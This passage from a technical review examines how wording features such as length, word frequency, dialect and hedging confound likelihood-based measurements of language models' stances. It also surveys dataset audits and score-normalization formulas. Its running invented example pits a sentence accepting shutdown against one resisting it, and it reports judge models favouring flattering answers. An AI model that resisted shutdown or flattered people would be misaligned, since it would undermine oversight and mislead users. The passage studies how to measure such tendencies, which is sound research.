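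The appendix also prints nine sample pairs, some better matched than others. The two statements on business regulation have ten words each and nearly the same structure. On universal basic income, the left-leaning statement has 16 words and praises the policy for providing financial security, while the right-leaning one has 11 and warns that it "discourages work". That pair differs in length and sentiment as well as stance. Across the nine pairs, the left side averages 13.7 words and the right side 12.7. Nine pairs are far too few to judge the dataset by, but if the same average difference held across all 13,855 pairs, averaging over them would not remove it.

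Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a systematic difference in style, and their own checks hint at one. They had a language model judge whether each statement was liberal or conservative, then read the statements it was least able to place. Few of these were clearly wrong, and the problem with those few was more often that they expressed a suitable view in the other side's style. One made the conservative case for school choice in a style they considered more typical of the left. These mismatches imply that the two sides have recognizable styles.

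Fulay and colleagues used TwinViews to test reward models, which score responses during post-training, and did not measure base-model likelihoods. They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model gave left-leaning statements a higher average reward than right-leaning ones, even though they had removed the little political content they found in the training data.

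The reward models' political skew could have come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negation, for example, a model that learned to penalize "not" would also penalize right-leaning statements. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained an n-gram baseline on each of the four datasets. This much simpler model uses only counts of single words and of two- and three-word sequences, with no other information about truth or politics. If it showed the same skew, style could explain the reward models' skew.

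The baseline reproduced the skew on one dataset, a set of simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote. On the other three (TruthfulQA, FEVER and SciQ), its results had no clear relationship to those of the reward models. This is decent evidence that short word patterns don't explain most of the skew. It's weaker evidence about TwinViews itself, because the baseline learned to separate true from false, not left from right. A large model may also pick up on stylistic patterns that span more than three words.

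### Training a classifier on the wording alone

A more direct audit is to train a simple classifier to predict which side a sentence is on from its surface features, then test it on pairs it has not seen. Both sentences of a pair must be in the same set, training or test, or the classifier can benefit from having seen half of a test pair. If it does better than chance, the sides differ in wording and the pairs may be confounded; otherwise, the features it used don't distinguish the sides.

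A classifier can find combinations of small differences that a feature-by-feature comparison would miss. Audits can report its performance as accuracy or as AUC, the measure that Hu and colleagues used on their pooled sentences. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sentence from one side scores higher than a randomly chosen sentence from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

Namjoo and colleagues ran this audit on TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The classifier used no information from the questions, only six features of the answers: the number of negation words, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging, the number of words, average word length, and the variety of the vocabulary. It identified the true answers with 68.9 percent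 accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497.

The averages for the two sides show where the signal came from:

| | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | about 5 | about 2 |
| Negation words per answer | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Answers that open with a negation | 25% | 6% |

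The word "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592, while removing hedging lowered it only to 0.707 because hedges were rare on both sides. Namjoo and colleagues caution that negation often belongs in these answers. The questions ask, for example, what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds, and the true answer is often that nothing happens. Negation also belongs in values that consist of prohibitions, and removing every "not" would distort them.

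They also applied the six features to 13 other datasets, and the results varied widely. In HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, the AUC was 0.973, mostly because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. In MedHallu, a medical dataset of the same kind, the AUC was 0.821, and word count alone gave 0.710. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, had an AUC of 0.509, close to chance. So imbalance in these six features is avoidable, at least when the two sides don't differ in something as fundamental as a value.

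The preference pairs that developers use in post-training each consist of two responses to the same request, one of which a judge has marked as better. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a well-known set of these pairs from Anthropic and found it fairly balanced. The preferred responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, and both contained refusals at almost the same rate. Length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which response was preferred.

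However, checking features individually can miss a problem. *Style over Substance* (2026) studied pairs of descriptions of emotions written by several AI systems. A classifier given only the name of the system that wrote each description scored 65.5, about as high as seven-billion-parameter judge models that read the descriptions. Random guessing scores about 50. Length alone scored 56.1, and restricting the comparison to pairs of similar length barely changed the overall pattern. A classifier based on word counts identified the system that wrote a description 99.5 percent of the time. One author, human or machine, should therefore write both sides of a stance pair.

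The two sides of a pair can also differ in wording when the same author writes both. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) assembled story pairs for 1,036 contrasts relevant to AI safety, such as compassion and cruelty. For each pair, a language model wrote a shared setup and two continuations with the same characters and genre. A classifier trained on words and two-word phrases from the English stories told the two sides apart with a median AUC of 0.986 over the 1,036 contrasts. Removing common function words such as "the" and "to" lowered the median only to 0.984. Egoism and altruism were among the hardest to tell apart, with an AUC of 0.719.

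A high score, such as 0.986, from a classifier that reads every word is weak evidence of a confound, because the classifier may simply be detecting the stance. Two sentences that take opposite sides must differ in at least one word. "Sorry", for example, appeared in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one, but apologizing is a large part of admitting an error.

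One way around this is to use only features that carry no content. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses 27 such features, including word length, sentence length and punctuation rates, to audit datasets of human and machine writing. But an audit that leaves out words can miss real differences. In two collections of scientific abstracts, four formatting features, such as line breaks and dashes, gave an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.55, while a word-based classifier reached at least 0.99. For stance pairs, it makes sense to run both kinds of classifier. If the content-free one succeeds, there is a problem to fix. If only the word-based one succeeds, someone has to read the words it relied on and decide which ones express the value.

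When an audit finds an imbalance, the easiest repair is to delete pairs. Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the TruthfulQA pair that contributed most to the difference between the sides, refitting the classifier each time, and then restored any pairs that did not worsen the imbalance. They kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the AUC fell to 0.528. Deleting pairs also changes the mix of topics the test covers. The final set kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the category "Misconceptions" but only one of the ten about politics. In a set of stance pairs, deletion would probably first remove the values that are hardest to express in matched wording.

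### A difference in wording may not affect the model

A high AUC doesn't mean that the difference in wording moved any model's score, because $b_k$ could still be close to zero. Two of the studies above tested this and reached different conclusions.

Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs with the wording reversed, so that the false answers opened with a negation, contained a hedge and were longer. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal states of several language models as input. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier picked the true answer in 63.4 percent of naturally worded pairs but only 26.7 percent of the reversed ones, far below chance. Training on the 476 remaining pairs instead raised accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0 percent. The imbalance in the data hardly misled the classifier for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 58.8 percent on the reversed pairs, and the cleaner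 training data made no real difference.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested how much individual words affect a model's internal representation of a concept. For ten contrasts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with bland nouns such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the representation. In eight of the ten cases it barely changed, and its cosine similarity with the original was between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 would mean an identical direction). The exceptions were universalism, at 0.91, and a contrast about utilitarian pressure, at 0.78. Sentence probability is likely to be far more sensitive to such replacements, since every replaced word contributes its own term to the log-probability.

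Researchers can also look for the effect in a model's responses. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test based on professional codes of ethics, compares benign requests with requests that conflict with a code. Models refused the conflicting requests more often. If length explained this, refusals should become more frequent as requests get longer, and the gap between the two kinds should shrink where their lengths overlap. Refusals did not become more frequent with length, and the gap stayed between 0.177 and 0.224 in all four length groups. But refusing is a decision about a whole request, and there is no reason for it to depend on length the way a sum of token log-probabilities does.

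A low AUC also does not prove that the pairs are free of surface confounds. Namjoo and colleagues point out that their result covers only the six features they chose, and only the answers read without the questions. They did not measure sentiment, specificity, politeness or register, so stance pairs could pass the same audit and still differ in those four of the seven features.

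## Experiments that change the wording and keep the content

To measure how strongly a surface feature affects log-probability (the coefficient $b_k$), a researcher can change that feature in a sentence, keep the content the same, and compare the scores. Few researchers have done this with the likelihoods of base models, though more have done it with reward models. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with jargon, that is evidence that jargon can affect a learned score, but not that it makes a sentence more probable. Rare technical words most likely make a sentence less probable.

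### Word frequency

Word frequency is the best-measured surface feature. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds the BLiMP grammar test with words of different frequencies. It keeps BLiMP's 67 kinds of grammatical contrast and draws new nouns, verbs and adjectives from three bands of the Zipf scale: common (3.5 to 5.5), rare (2.4 to 3.2) and very rare (1.2 to 2.2). Each band has 1,000 sentence pairs per contrast. One pair in the common band contrasts "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" with "Andrea isn't responded by Irene". One in the very rare band contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence using "lolled" instead of "lugged".

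They scored the sentences with seven base models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell steadily as the words became rarer, by an average of 2.58 between the most and least frequent bins (2.20 for the least affected model and 2.89 for the most affected). The sentences average about eight words, so a sentence's total log-probability falls by about 20. Only three or four of those words come from the frequency bands, so each swapped word accounts for a drop of roughly 6, which makes the sentence about 400 times less probable.

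Yet the share of pairs in which the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the common band to the very rare one, and that sentence's average lead fell only from 2.70 to 2.62. The drop was small because White and Arase made both sentences in a pair about equally rare. "Enterprisers" and "gasman" appear in both sentences, and "lugged" and "lolled" are both rare verbs. In the additive model, $b_k$ is large but $d_k$ is close to zero, so their product is also close to zero.

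A stance pair has no such protection if its sides differ in word frequency. If one rare word lowers a sentence's score by about 6, that is more than twice the average penalty for a grammatical mistake and nearly the whole gap of −6.3 in the invented shutdown pair. "Eating meat is speciesist" could score lower than "Eating meat is fine" just because "speciesist" is a rare word, whatever the model had learned about the ethics of eating meat.

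FreqBLiMP contains one accidental test of what happens without matching word frequency. One kind of sentence with "there" as its subject needs a verb from a short list, and when too few of those verbs were rare enough, White and Arase used the nearest ones available. In the very rare band, 74 percent of the unacceptable sentences had a key verb in the intended range, but none of the acceptable ones did. The acceptable sentences therefore probably had more common verbs, which should raise their probability for a reason unrelated to grammar. Consistent with this, accuracy was 2.5 points higher in the very rare band than in the common band when the researchers compared probabilities, but 12.4 points lower when they asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable. Both figures varied widely between models, and White and Arase interpret this set cautiously.

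The figure of 6 per word probably overstates the effect of rarity alone, because the experiment kept the grammar fixed but not the content. A gasman lugging enterprisers, for example, is an unlikely subject however it is worded. White and Arase looked up related words from their sentences, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. About 18 percent of the word pairs from the common band never occurred in the corpus, compared with 86 percent from the very rare band. Some of the drop in probability must come from these odd combinations. Swapping synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", would give a cleaner estimate.

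Using equally rare words in both sentences also works better for some contrasts than for others. Models remained accurate on contrasts that depend on agreement between words, such as "this book" and "these book". Accuracy on one set of passives fell by 14.1 points, because a model has to distinguish verbs that take an object, such as "lug", from verbs that don't, such as "loll". On the sentence types where the models' accuracy fell, three native speakers also did worse with rare words, choosing correctly in 97.7 percent of the common pairs they could decide and 87.7 percent of the very rare ones. Stance pairs are more like the passives, since the stance often depends on the meaning of one or two words, so a pair with an equally obscure word on each side may test a model's vocabulary more than its values.

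Rare words also tend to break into more tokens. Sentences in the common and very rare bands have nearly the same number of words, but average 9.7 and 14.0 tokens respectively. The effects of frequency and length therefore overlap, which makes it harder to correct for either.

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) appears to contradict these findings. It compared grammatical sentences that ended in a common or a rare noun and reported no significant difference in surprisal (negative log-probability). But its statistical model included the nouns' difference in frequency as a separate predictor, which may have absorbed the effect being tested. The steady decline in all seven of White and Arase's base models is stronger evidence.

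Word frequency affects reward models too, though less consistently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and then did the same for the best and worst things. More frequent words scored significantly higher in eight models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst". After adjusting for sentiment, the counts were five, two and eight, respectively. The researchers suspect that the effect comes from the reward models' base models. They had also tried using the log-probabilities of fine-tuned language models, but these gave too much weight to common tokens such as "The" and "A".

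### Register

Researchers have studied register mainly through dialect, because a writer can put the same message into two dialects. In sociolinguists' matched guise technique, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They placed tweets in African American English, and Standard American English versions of the same tweets, into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives as the next word.

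The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the score for an adjective $x$ in a prompt $v$ as

$$q(x; v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid v(t_a^i))}{P(x \mid v(t_s^i))}$$

where $t_a^i$ is the $i$-th tweet in African American English, $t_s^i$ is its Standard version, and $n$ is the number of pairs, here 2,019. A positive score means that the adjective is more probable after the African American English version.

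Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2 associated most strongly with African American English were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". In another experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant with a tweet as the only evidence. They convicted in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard English. These results combine the matched tweets with a second, unmatched set, but the researchers report that the two sets were consistent. They also tested Appalachian English and noisy text, and concluded that a general penalty for nonstandard writing can't explain the associations.

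This experiment measures the probability of a word that follows the tweet, not of the tweet itself, so it doesn't give a $b_k$ for register. But it shows that register changes what a model predicts about the speaker. That matters for stance pairs because a model averages over possible speakers. If a sentence opens in the style of a legal contract or a teenager's text message, the model gives more weight to people who write that way, which can change the probability of the stance in the rest of the sentence. The additive model leaves out such interactions.

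*Aligning to What?* (2025) reused the method in a study of the limits of training on human feedback, and *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extended it to four varieties of English and to decisions about housing. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the two versions of a tweet either separately or together, and the bias was stronger when the models rated them together. A likelihood test that shows a model both responses before scoring them, as Li and colleagues' test does, may therefore be more sensitive to register than one that scores each sentence separately.

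*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of register on likelihood. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English and had Google's Gemini rewrite each one in Standard English. They split both versions into an opening and a continuation, then measured the log-probability of each continuation after each opening. If register mattered only through consistency, the continuation that matched the opening would be more probable. Instead, all six models tested (14 to 70 billion parameters) assigned a higher probability to the Standard English continuation after either opening. Among the dialect features, constructions such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect.

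The paper's summary score is the sum of the Standard continuation's log-probability leads after the two openings. It ranged from 34.9 to 89.3 across the models, an average lead of about 17 to 45 per opening. Even the smallest average is nearly three times the gap in the invented shutdown pair.

Three things limit how far these results apply to stance pairs. Gemini wrote the Standard versions and people wrote the originals, so the lead also reflects typos, abbreviations and other differences between tweets and Gemini's prose. The difference between two dialects on social media is also probably larger than the difference between, for example, a campaign speech and a policy paper. Finally, all six models were instruction-tuned, which can change the probabilities they assign to bare sentences. In White and Arase's grammar test, the base version of Gemma-4-31B gave the grammatical sentence the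 higher probability in 77.4 percent of pairs, while the instruction-tuned version did so in only 58.9 percent. For the large Llama and Qwen models, though, the two versions differed by only about one point.

Evidence from base models is similar but less controlled. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) measured the perplexity of DeepMind's Gopher models on tweets from two corpora, one aligned with African American speakers and one with White speakers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a higher value means less predictable text. Perplexity was higher for the African American tweets at every model size, and the gap did not close in larger models. However, the tweets in the two corpora differed in content. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) used matched texts and had models fill in missing passages.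 The passages were easier for the models to predict in mainstream English, and the gap was largest for verb phrases.

Reward models also respond to dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 percent less often on texts in African American Language, and often scored those texts below their counterparts in mainstream English.

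### Length, specificity, jargon and flattery

Extra words usually lower a sentence's total log-probability. The average drop per token is the natural log of the perplexity. For the Standard English text in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, perplexity ranged from 15.5 to 56.3 across the six models, so the average drop was 2.7 to 4.0 per token. At that rate, the three extra tokens in the compliant sentence about shutdown would lower its total by 8 to 12, more than the entire gap, though predictable tokens would lower it less.

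The best experiment on specificity, jargon and flattery, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), tested models that judge answers. It also covered length and list formatting. For 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to make a plainer one for comparison. Four reward models scored both versions, three chatbots (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them, and three people judged each pair.

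Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the majority of human judges. A skew of 50 percent means no overall lean. Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 percent. A high skew isn't necessarily a mistake, because people liked lists too, and the reward models' miscalibration for lists was only about 15 percent. For jargon and vagueness, it exceeded 50 percent, meaning the reward models disagreed with people more often than not. Miscalibration averaged 39.4 percent over all five features.

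The reward models scored the flattering answer higher about as often as people preferred it, but their choices on individual pairs often differed from people's. The chatbots chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

The preferences probably come partly from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the preference pairs used to train the reward models. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for lists. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and preference averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the wrong choice. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5 percent, with the largest improvement for vagueness.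 This suggests that training can turn a weak pattern in the data into a strong preference, and the same could happen with a weak link between style and stance.

The rewrites did not isolate each feature perfectly. In the printed example for jargon, a 9-word sentence about exercise became 15 words long, so a bias toward longer answers would also favor the rewrite.

None of these figures can be used as a $b_k$. Longer answers tend to get higher reward but lower log-probability, so using the reward result to correct for length would adjust a stance pair in the wrong direction. The same is probably true of jargon, since rare words lowered log-probabilities so much in White and Arase's test. Vagueness may shift reward and log-probability in the same direction, because vague sentences tend to use common words, but there seems to be no published measurement of its effect on likelihood.

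### Sentiment, hedging and politeness

There also seems to be no published experiment that changes a sentence's sentiment, keeps its content and records the change in a base model's likelihood. The nearest evidence comes from word counts. In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) looked up the frequencies of English, German and Spanish words that people had rated for pleasantness, using a trillion-token web corpus. Pleasant words were more common, with a correlation between pleasantness and negative log-probability of −0.37 in English, −0.33 in German and −0.40 in Spanish.

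Pleasantness therefore accounts for only 11 to 16 percent of the variation. For example, "party" and "sunrise" have the same rating, but "party" is about 21 times as common. The correlation also weakened when Garcia and colleagues took neighboring words into account. With sequences of four words, it was −0.25 in English and −0.05 in German, although they note that estimates from longer sequences are less accurate. A language model uses far more context, so the average effect of pleasantness on its probabilities could be even smaller.

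*Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), another large study, disputes even the basic correlation. It collected ratings of 100,000 words from 24 corpora in ten languages and found more positive words than negative ones, but this bias was largely independent of how often people used the words. If that is right, an average positive word isn't more probable than an average negative one. Garcia and colleagues had already criticized an English study with a similar result for collecting its ratings online with too little control. Their own lists are better controlled but much smaller, with about 1,000 to 3,000 words per language. The disagreement is unresolved, and neither study tested a language model.

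Context may matter more than any general bias toward positive or negative words. *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts* (2022) gave RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews, and compared the probabilities of 400 positive and 400 negative words. On average, positive words were more probable with positive reviews, and negative words with negative ones. Christian and colleagues found a similar reversal in reward models, which favored positive words for the "greatest thing ever" and negative words for the "worst thing ever". Sentiment therefore has no single $b_k$. Harsh words may be the more predictable choice in a pair about torture but the less predictable one in a pair about friendship.

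There seems to be no available measurement of how hedging or politeness changes a sentence's likelihood under a base model when the content is held fixed. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) divides expressions of confidence into weakeners, such as hedges, and strengtheners, but it studies how people interpret these expressions when a model uses them.

The arithmetic does show what such an experiment would need to measure. Suppose someone inserts a hedge $h$ between the opening $a$ of a sentence and the remaining words $r$. The log-probability changes by

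$$\log P(h \mid a) + \big[\log P(r \mid a, h) - \log P(r \mid a)\big]$$

The first term is the log probability of the hedge itself and can't be positive. The term in brackets is the hedge's effect on the log probability of the words that follow, which can be positive or negative. If "probably" has a probability of 0.02 after "I would", the first term is −3.9, and the rest of the sentence would have to become 50 times more probable to keep the total the same. A hedge in the middle of a sentence will therefore usually lower the sentence's probability, but it doesn't have to. The same formula applies to an inserted "please" or "kindly". Anyone with access to a base model's probabilities could calculate both terms for a few hundred stance pairs, separately for each side.

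### The effects compared

Sizes in log-probability use natural logarithms. The entries for vagueness, jargon and flattery concern learned preferences and can't be converted into log-probabilities.

| Feature | Best evidence | Direction | Size | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | White and Arase | Rarer words lower the log-probability | 2.58 per word between extreme bins; roughly 6 per word swapped, including some effect of odd content | Seven base models |
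| Length | Perplexities in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | More tokens usually lower the total | Average cost of 2.7 to 4.0 per token | Six instruction-tuned models |
| Register (dialect) | *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | African American English scores below Standard English | 17 to 45 per continuation, including other differences between tweets and machine prose | Six instruction-tuned models |
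| Sentiment | Garcia and colleagues | Positive words are more common, but the direction varies with context | Correlation of −0.33 to −0.40 between pleasantness and negative log-probability | None (word counts) |
| Specificity | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Models favor vague answers more than people do | Disagreement with people in over 50% of pairs | Four reward models |
| Jargon | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Models favor jargon more than people do | Disagreement with people in over 50% of pairs | Four reward models |
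| Flattery | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Models favor flattering answers | Preferred in about 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people | Three chatbots acting as judges |
| Hedging | No measurement found | Probably lowers the log-probability | Unknown | None |
| Politeness | No measurement found | Unknown | Unknown | None |

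## Adjusting the score for length, word frequency and baseline probability

Researchers who don't want to rewrite their sentences can adjust the scores instead. This adjustment, called normalization, takes only a little arithmetic once a model has scored the text. There are at least six formulas for it, and the choice of formula can change which of two sentences scores higher.

The invented shutdown pair is enough to show this. Sentence A is the hedged one that accepts shutdown, and B is the blunt one that resists it. The formulas use the following numbers, all invented except the character counts:

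| | A (accepts shutdown) | B (resists shutdown) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, $p$ | −36.0 | −29.7 |
| Tokens, $L$ | 12 | 9 |
| Characters, $C$ | 61 | 48 |
| Summed unigram log-probability, $u$ | −84.0 | −67.5 |
| Log-probability after a neutral prompt | −40.0 | −32.0 |

A token's unigram log-probability is the logarithm of its overall frequency in text, whatever comes before it. The sum of these values over all tokens in the sentence is $u$.

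### Dividing by length

The simplest adjustment is the mean per token, $p/L$, which is meant to offset the drop in score from extra tokens. *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether models understand the meaning of grammatical constructions, uses the mean to compare plausible sentences with implausible ones. In the shutdown pair, A averages −3.0 per token and B averages −3.3, so A has the higher mean, which reverses the raw result.

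A has three more tokens than B and a total that is 6.3 lower, so each extra token lowers the total by 2.1 on average. B's tokens lower its total by 3.3 on average. The longer sentence has the higher mean whenever its extra tokens lower the total by less, on average, than the shorter sentence's tokens do, so padding with predictable words helps. Suppose A ended with "if they asked me to", and the two new tokens each lowered the total by 1.0. The total would fall to −38.0, but the mean would rise from −3.0 to −2.7, although the stance is the same. Huynh (2026) rejects the mean in *Consistency Without Alignment* because it replaces a bias towards short answers with a bias towards predictable ones.

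The mean also depends on how a model splits words into tokens. Suppose the word "speciesist" has a total log-probability of −10. If it is a single token, it contributes one score of −10 to the average. If the model splits it into three tokens, the last two are easy to guess from the first, and the scores might be −9.6, −0.2 and −0.2. The total is unchanged, but the average over the word is −3.3, so much of the penalty for using a rare word disappears.

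Bits per character avoids this problem by counting characters instead of tokens:

$$\text{BPC} = -\frac{\log_2 P(s)}{C}$$

Lower values mean more predictable text. A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.89, so this formula also favors A. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, point out that the measure depends on spelling, because the same word takes three characters in Czech ("puč") and six in German ("putsch"). Word choice within one language also affects the score. If a model assigns "terminate" and "stop" the same probability, the sentence with "terminate" gets the better score because its total is divided by more characters. Formal prose tends to use longer words, so bits per character may favor it.

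A gentler correction divides by a number that grows more slowly than length. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review, gives the formula for this penalized log-probability, or PenLP:

$$\text{PenLP} = \frac{p}{\big((5+L)/(5+1)\big)^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the raw score, and a larger $\alpha$ corrects more for length. In the shutdown pair, the score favors B for any $\alpha$ below about 0.99 but very narrowly favors A when $\alpha$ is 1. Two reasonable corrections for length can therefore favor different sentences.

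### Subtracting word frequency

SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for length and word frequency together:

$$\text{SLOR} = \frac{p-u}{L}$$

A rare word lowers both $p$ and $u$, so subtracting $u$ should remove the effect of its rarity. The resulting score is the average amount by which the context makes each token more predictable than its frequency alone would. SLOR is 4.0 for A and 4.2 for B, so B is ahead again. B's words are slightly rarer on average (−7.5 per token, against −7.0 for A), so subtracting $u$ raises B's score more.

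Pauls and Klein proposed SLOR in 2012. Lau, Clark and Lappin later found that it predicted how acceptable people found a sentence better than the other formulas they compared. Researchers still use it on pairs. In *BLiMP-RO*, for example, the acceptable sentence had the higher SLOR under a Romanian version of GPT-2 in 88 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the type of contrast. The weight the formula gives $u$ can matter a great deal in a stance pair, but it hardly matters in a grammar pair, because the two sentences share most of their words and so have nearly the same $u$.

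"Eating meat is fine" and "Eating meat is speciesist" show how SLOR can reverse a comparison. Suppose that "fine" and "speciesist" are single tokens with unigram log-probabilities of −8 and −16, and that their log-probabilities in this context are −4 and −9. The raw score is 5 higher for the "fine" sentence. SLOR subtracts the unigram log-probabilities, which gives 4 for "fine" and 7 for "speciesist", then divides by the four tokens in each sentence, so the "speciesist" sentence now leads by 0.75. Whether this correction is fair or excessive depends on how much a word's overall frequency still matters once a model has read the words before it.

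The evidence for SLOR as a general-purpose formula is mixed. Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, tested scores on 744 sentences from essays by learners of English. Subtracting the frequency term without dividing by length predicted people's ratings better than SLOR did, though the scores also included a count of misspellings. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that PenLP did better than SLOR for later models. Hu and colleagues, however, used five formulas to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. SLOR and the mean did best, although neither separated them well.

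### Estimating how much to correct

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, estimated the right amount of correction from data. Their formula, MORCELA, adds two adjustable numbers to SLOR:

$$\text{MORCELA} = \frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{L}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the score is identical to SLOR. A smaller $\beta$ corrects less for word frequency. A positive $\gamma$ adds $\gamma/L$ to the score, which raises it more for short sentences than for long ones and so partly offsets the division by length.

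Tjuatja and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately for 16 Pythia and OPT models with 14 million to 30 billion parameters. They used 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, which native English speakers in the United States had rated from 1 to 7 for acceptability. For each model, a linear regression predicted the ratings from $p/L$, $u/L$ and $1/L$, and the ratios of its coefficients gave $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The correlation with ratings of held-out sentences was up to 0.33 higher than with raw scores and up to 0.17 higher than with SLOR. But the largest Pythia model reached only about 0.66, while the ratings of two random groups of people had a correlation of 0.86.

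In every model, $\beta$ was below 1 (0.61 to 0.90) and $\gamma$ was above 0 (8.2 to 14.3), so SLOR overcorrects for both word frequency and length. Most of the improvement came from $\gamma$, and adjusting $\beta$ alone hardly helped. The best $\beta$ also fell as models grew, from 0.89 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.65 in the largest, probably because larger models are better at predicting rare words from context, such as the name of a chemical in a scientific article. Tjuatja and colleagues checked this on about 100 million tokens of text and found that the best $\beta$ was generally lower for models that predicted rare tokens better.

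The outcome for the shutdown pair is sensitive to these numbers. With $\gamma$ at 0, A scores $-3.0 + 7.0\beta$ and B scores $-3.3 + 7.5\beta$, so A wins only if $\beta$ is below 0.6. The fitted value for the largest OPT model is 0.611, so a slightly lower estimate would have reversed the result. Including $\gamma$ moves the pair away from this threshold, because $\gamma/9$ is larger than $\gamma/12$. With the fitted values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, B wins by 0.35 to 0.44 in all 16 models.

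That doesn't make B the right answer, because the raters judged how acceptable each sentence was, and A and B are both perfectly acceptable. The values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best predict acceptability may not be the ones that best isolate a stance. Researchers can check a formula for acceptability against people's ratings, but no comparable ratings exist for how far a base model leans towards accepting shutdown, so there is nothing to fit $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to.

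Paraphrases are one possible substitute. A researcher could write twenty versions of each of several hundred statements, varying the length and the rarity of the words but not the meaning. Two versions of one statement take the same side, so a difference between their scores must come from the wording. A regression with a separate intercept for each statement would then estimate the effects $b_k$ in the additive model. The adjustment works if new paraphrases of the same statement have adjusted scores that agree more closely than their raw scores do. Fitting the two sides of the issue separately as well would show whether $b_k$ depends on the stance.

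Another substitute is pairs of true and false statements about well-known facts. The researcher would choose the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that make the true statement score higher most often. This assumes that wording affects factual and value statements in the same way, which may not be true. No published study seems to have tried either approach on stance pairs.

### Subtracting the probability after a neutral prompt

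Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for a sentence's baseline probability, however that baseline comes about. The version that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, domain-conditional PMI, scores the same sentence after two prompts and takes the difference:

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}} = \log P(s \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(s \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

Holtzman and colleagues designed this correction for multiple-choice questions. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of the probability to "bathtub", which is close in meaning to "whirlpool bath" but isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" is also uncommon after almost any prompt. Subtracting its log-probability after a neutral prompt from its log-probability after the question removes that disadvantage. They used "?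 the answer is:" as the neutral prompt for this dataset. They had found that scoring answers with no prompt gave wildly varying baselines, since these models aren't trained to score isolated fragments of text.

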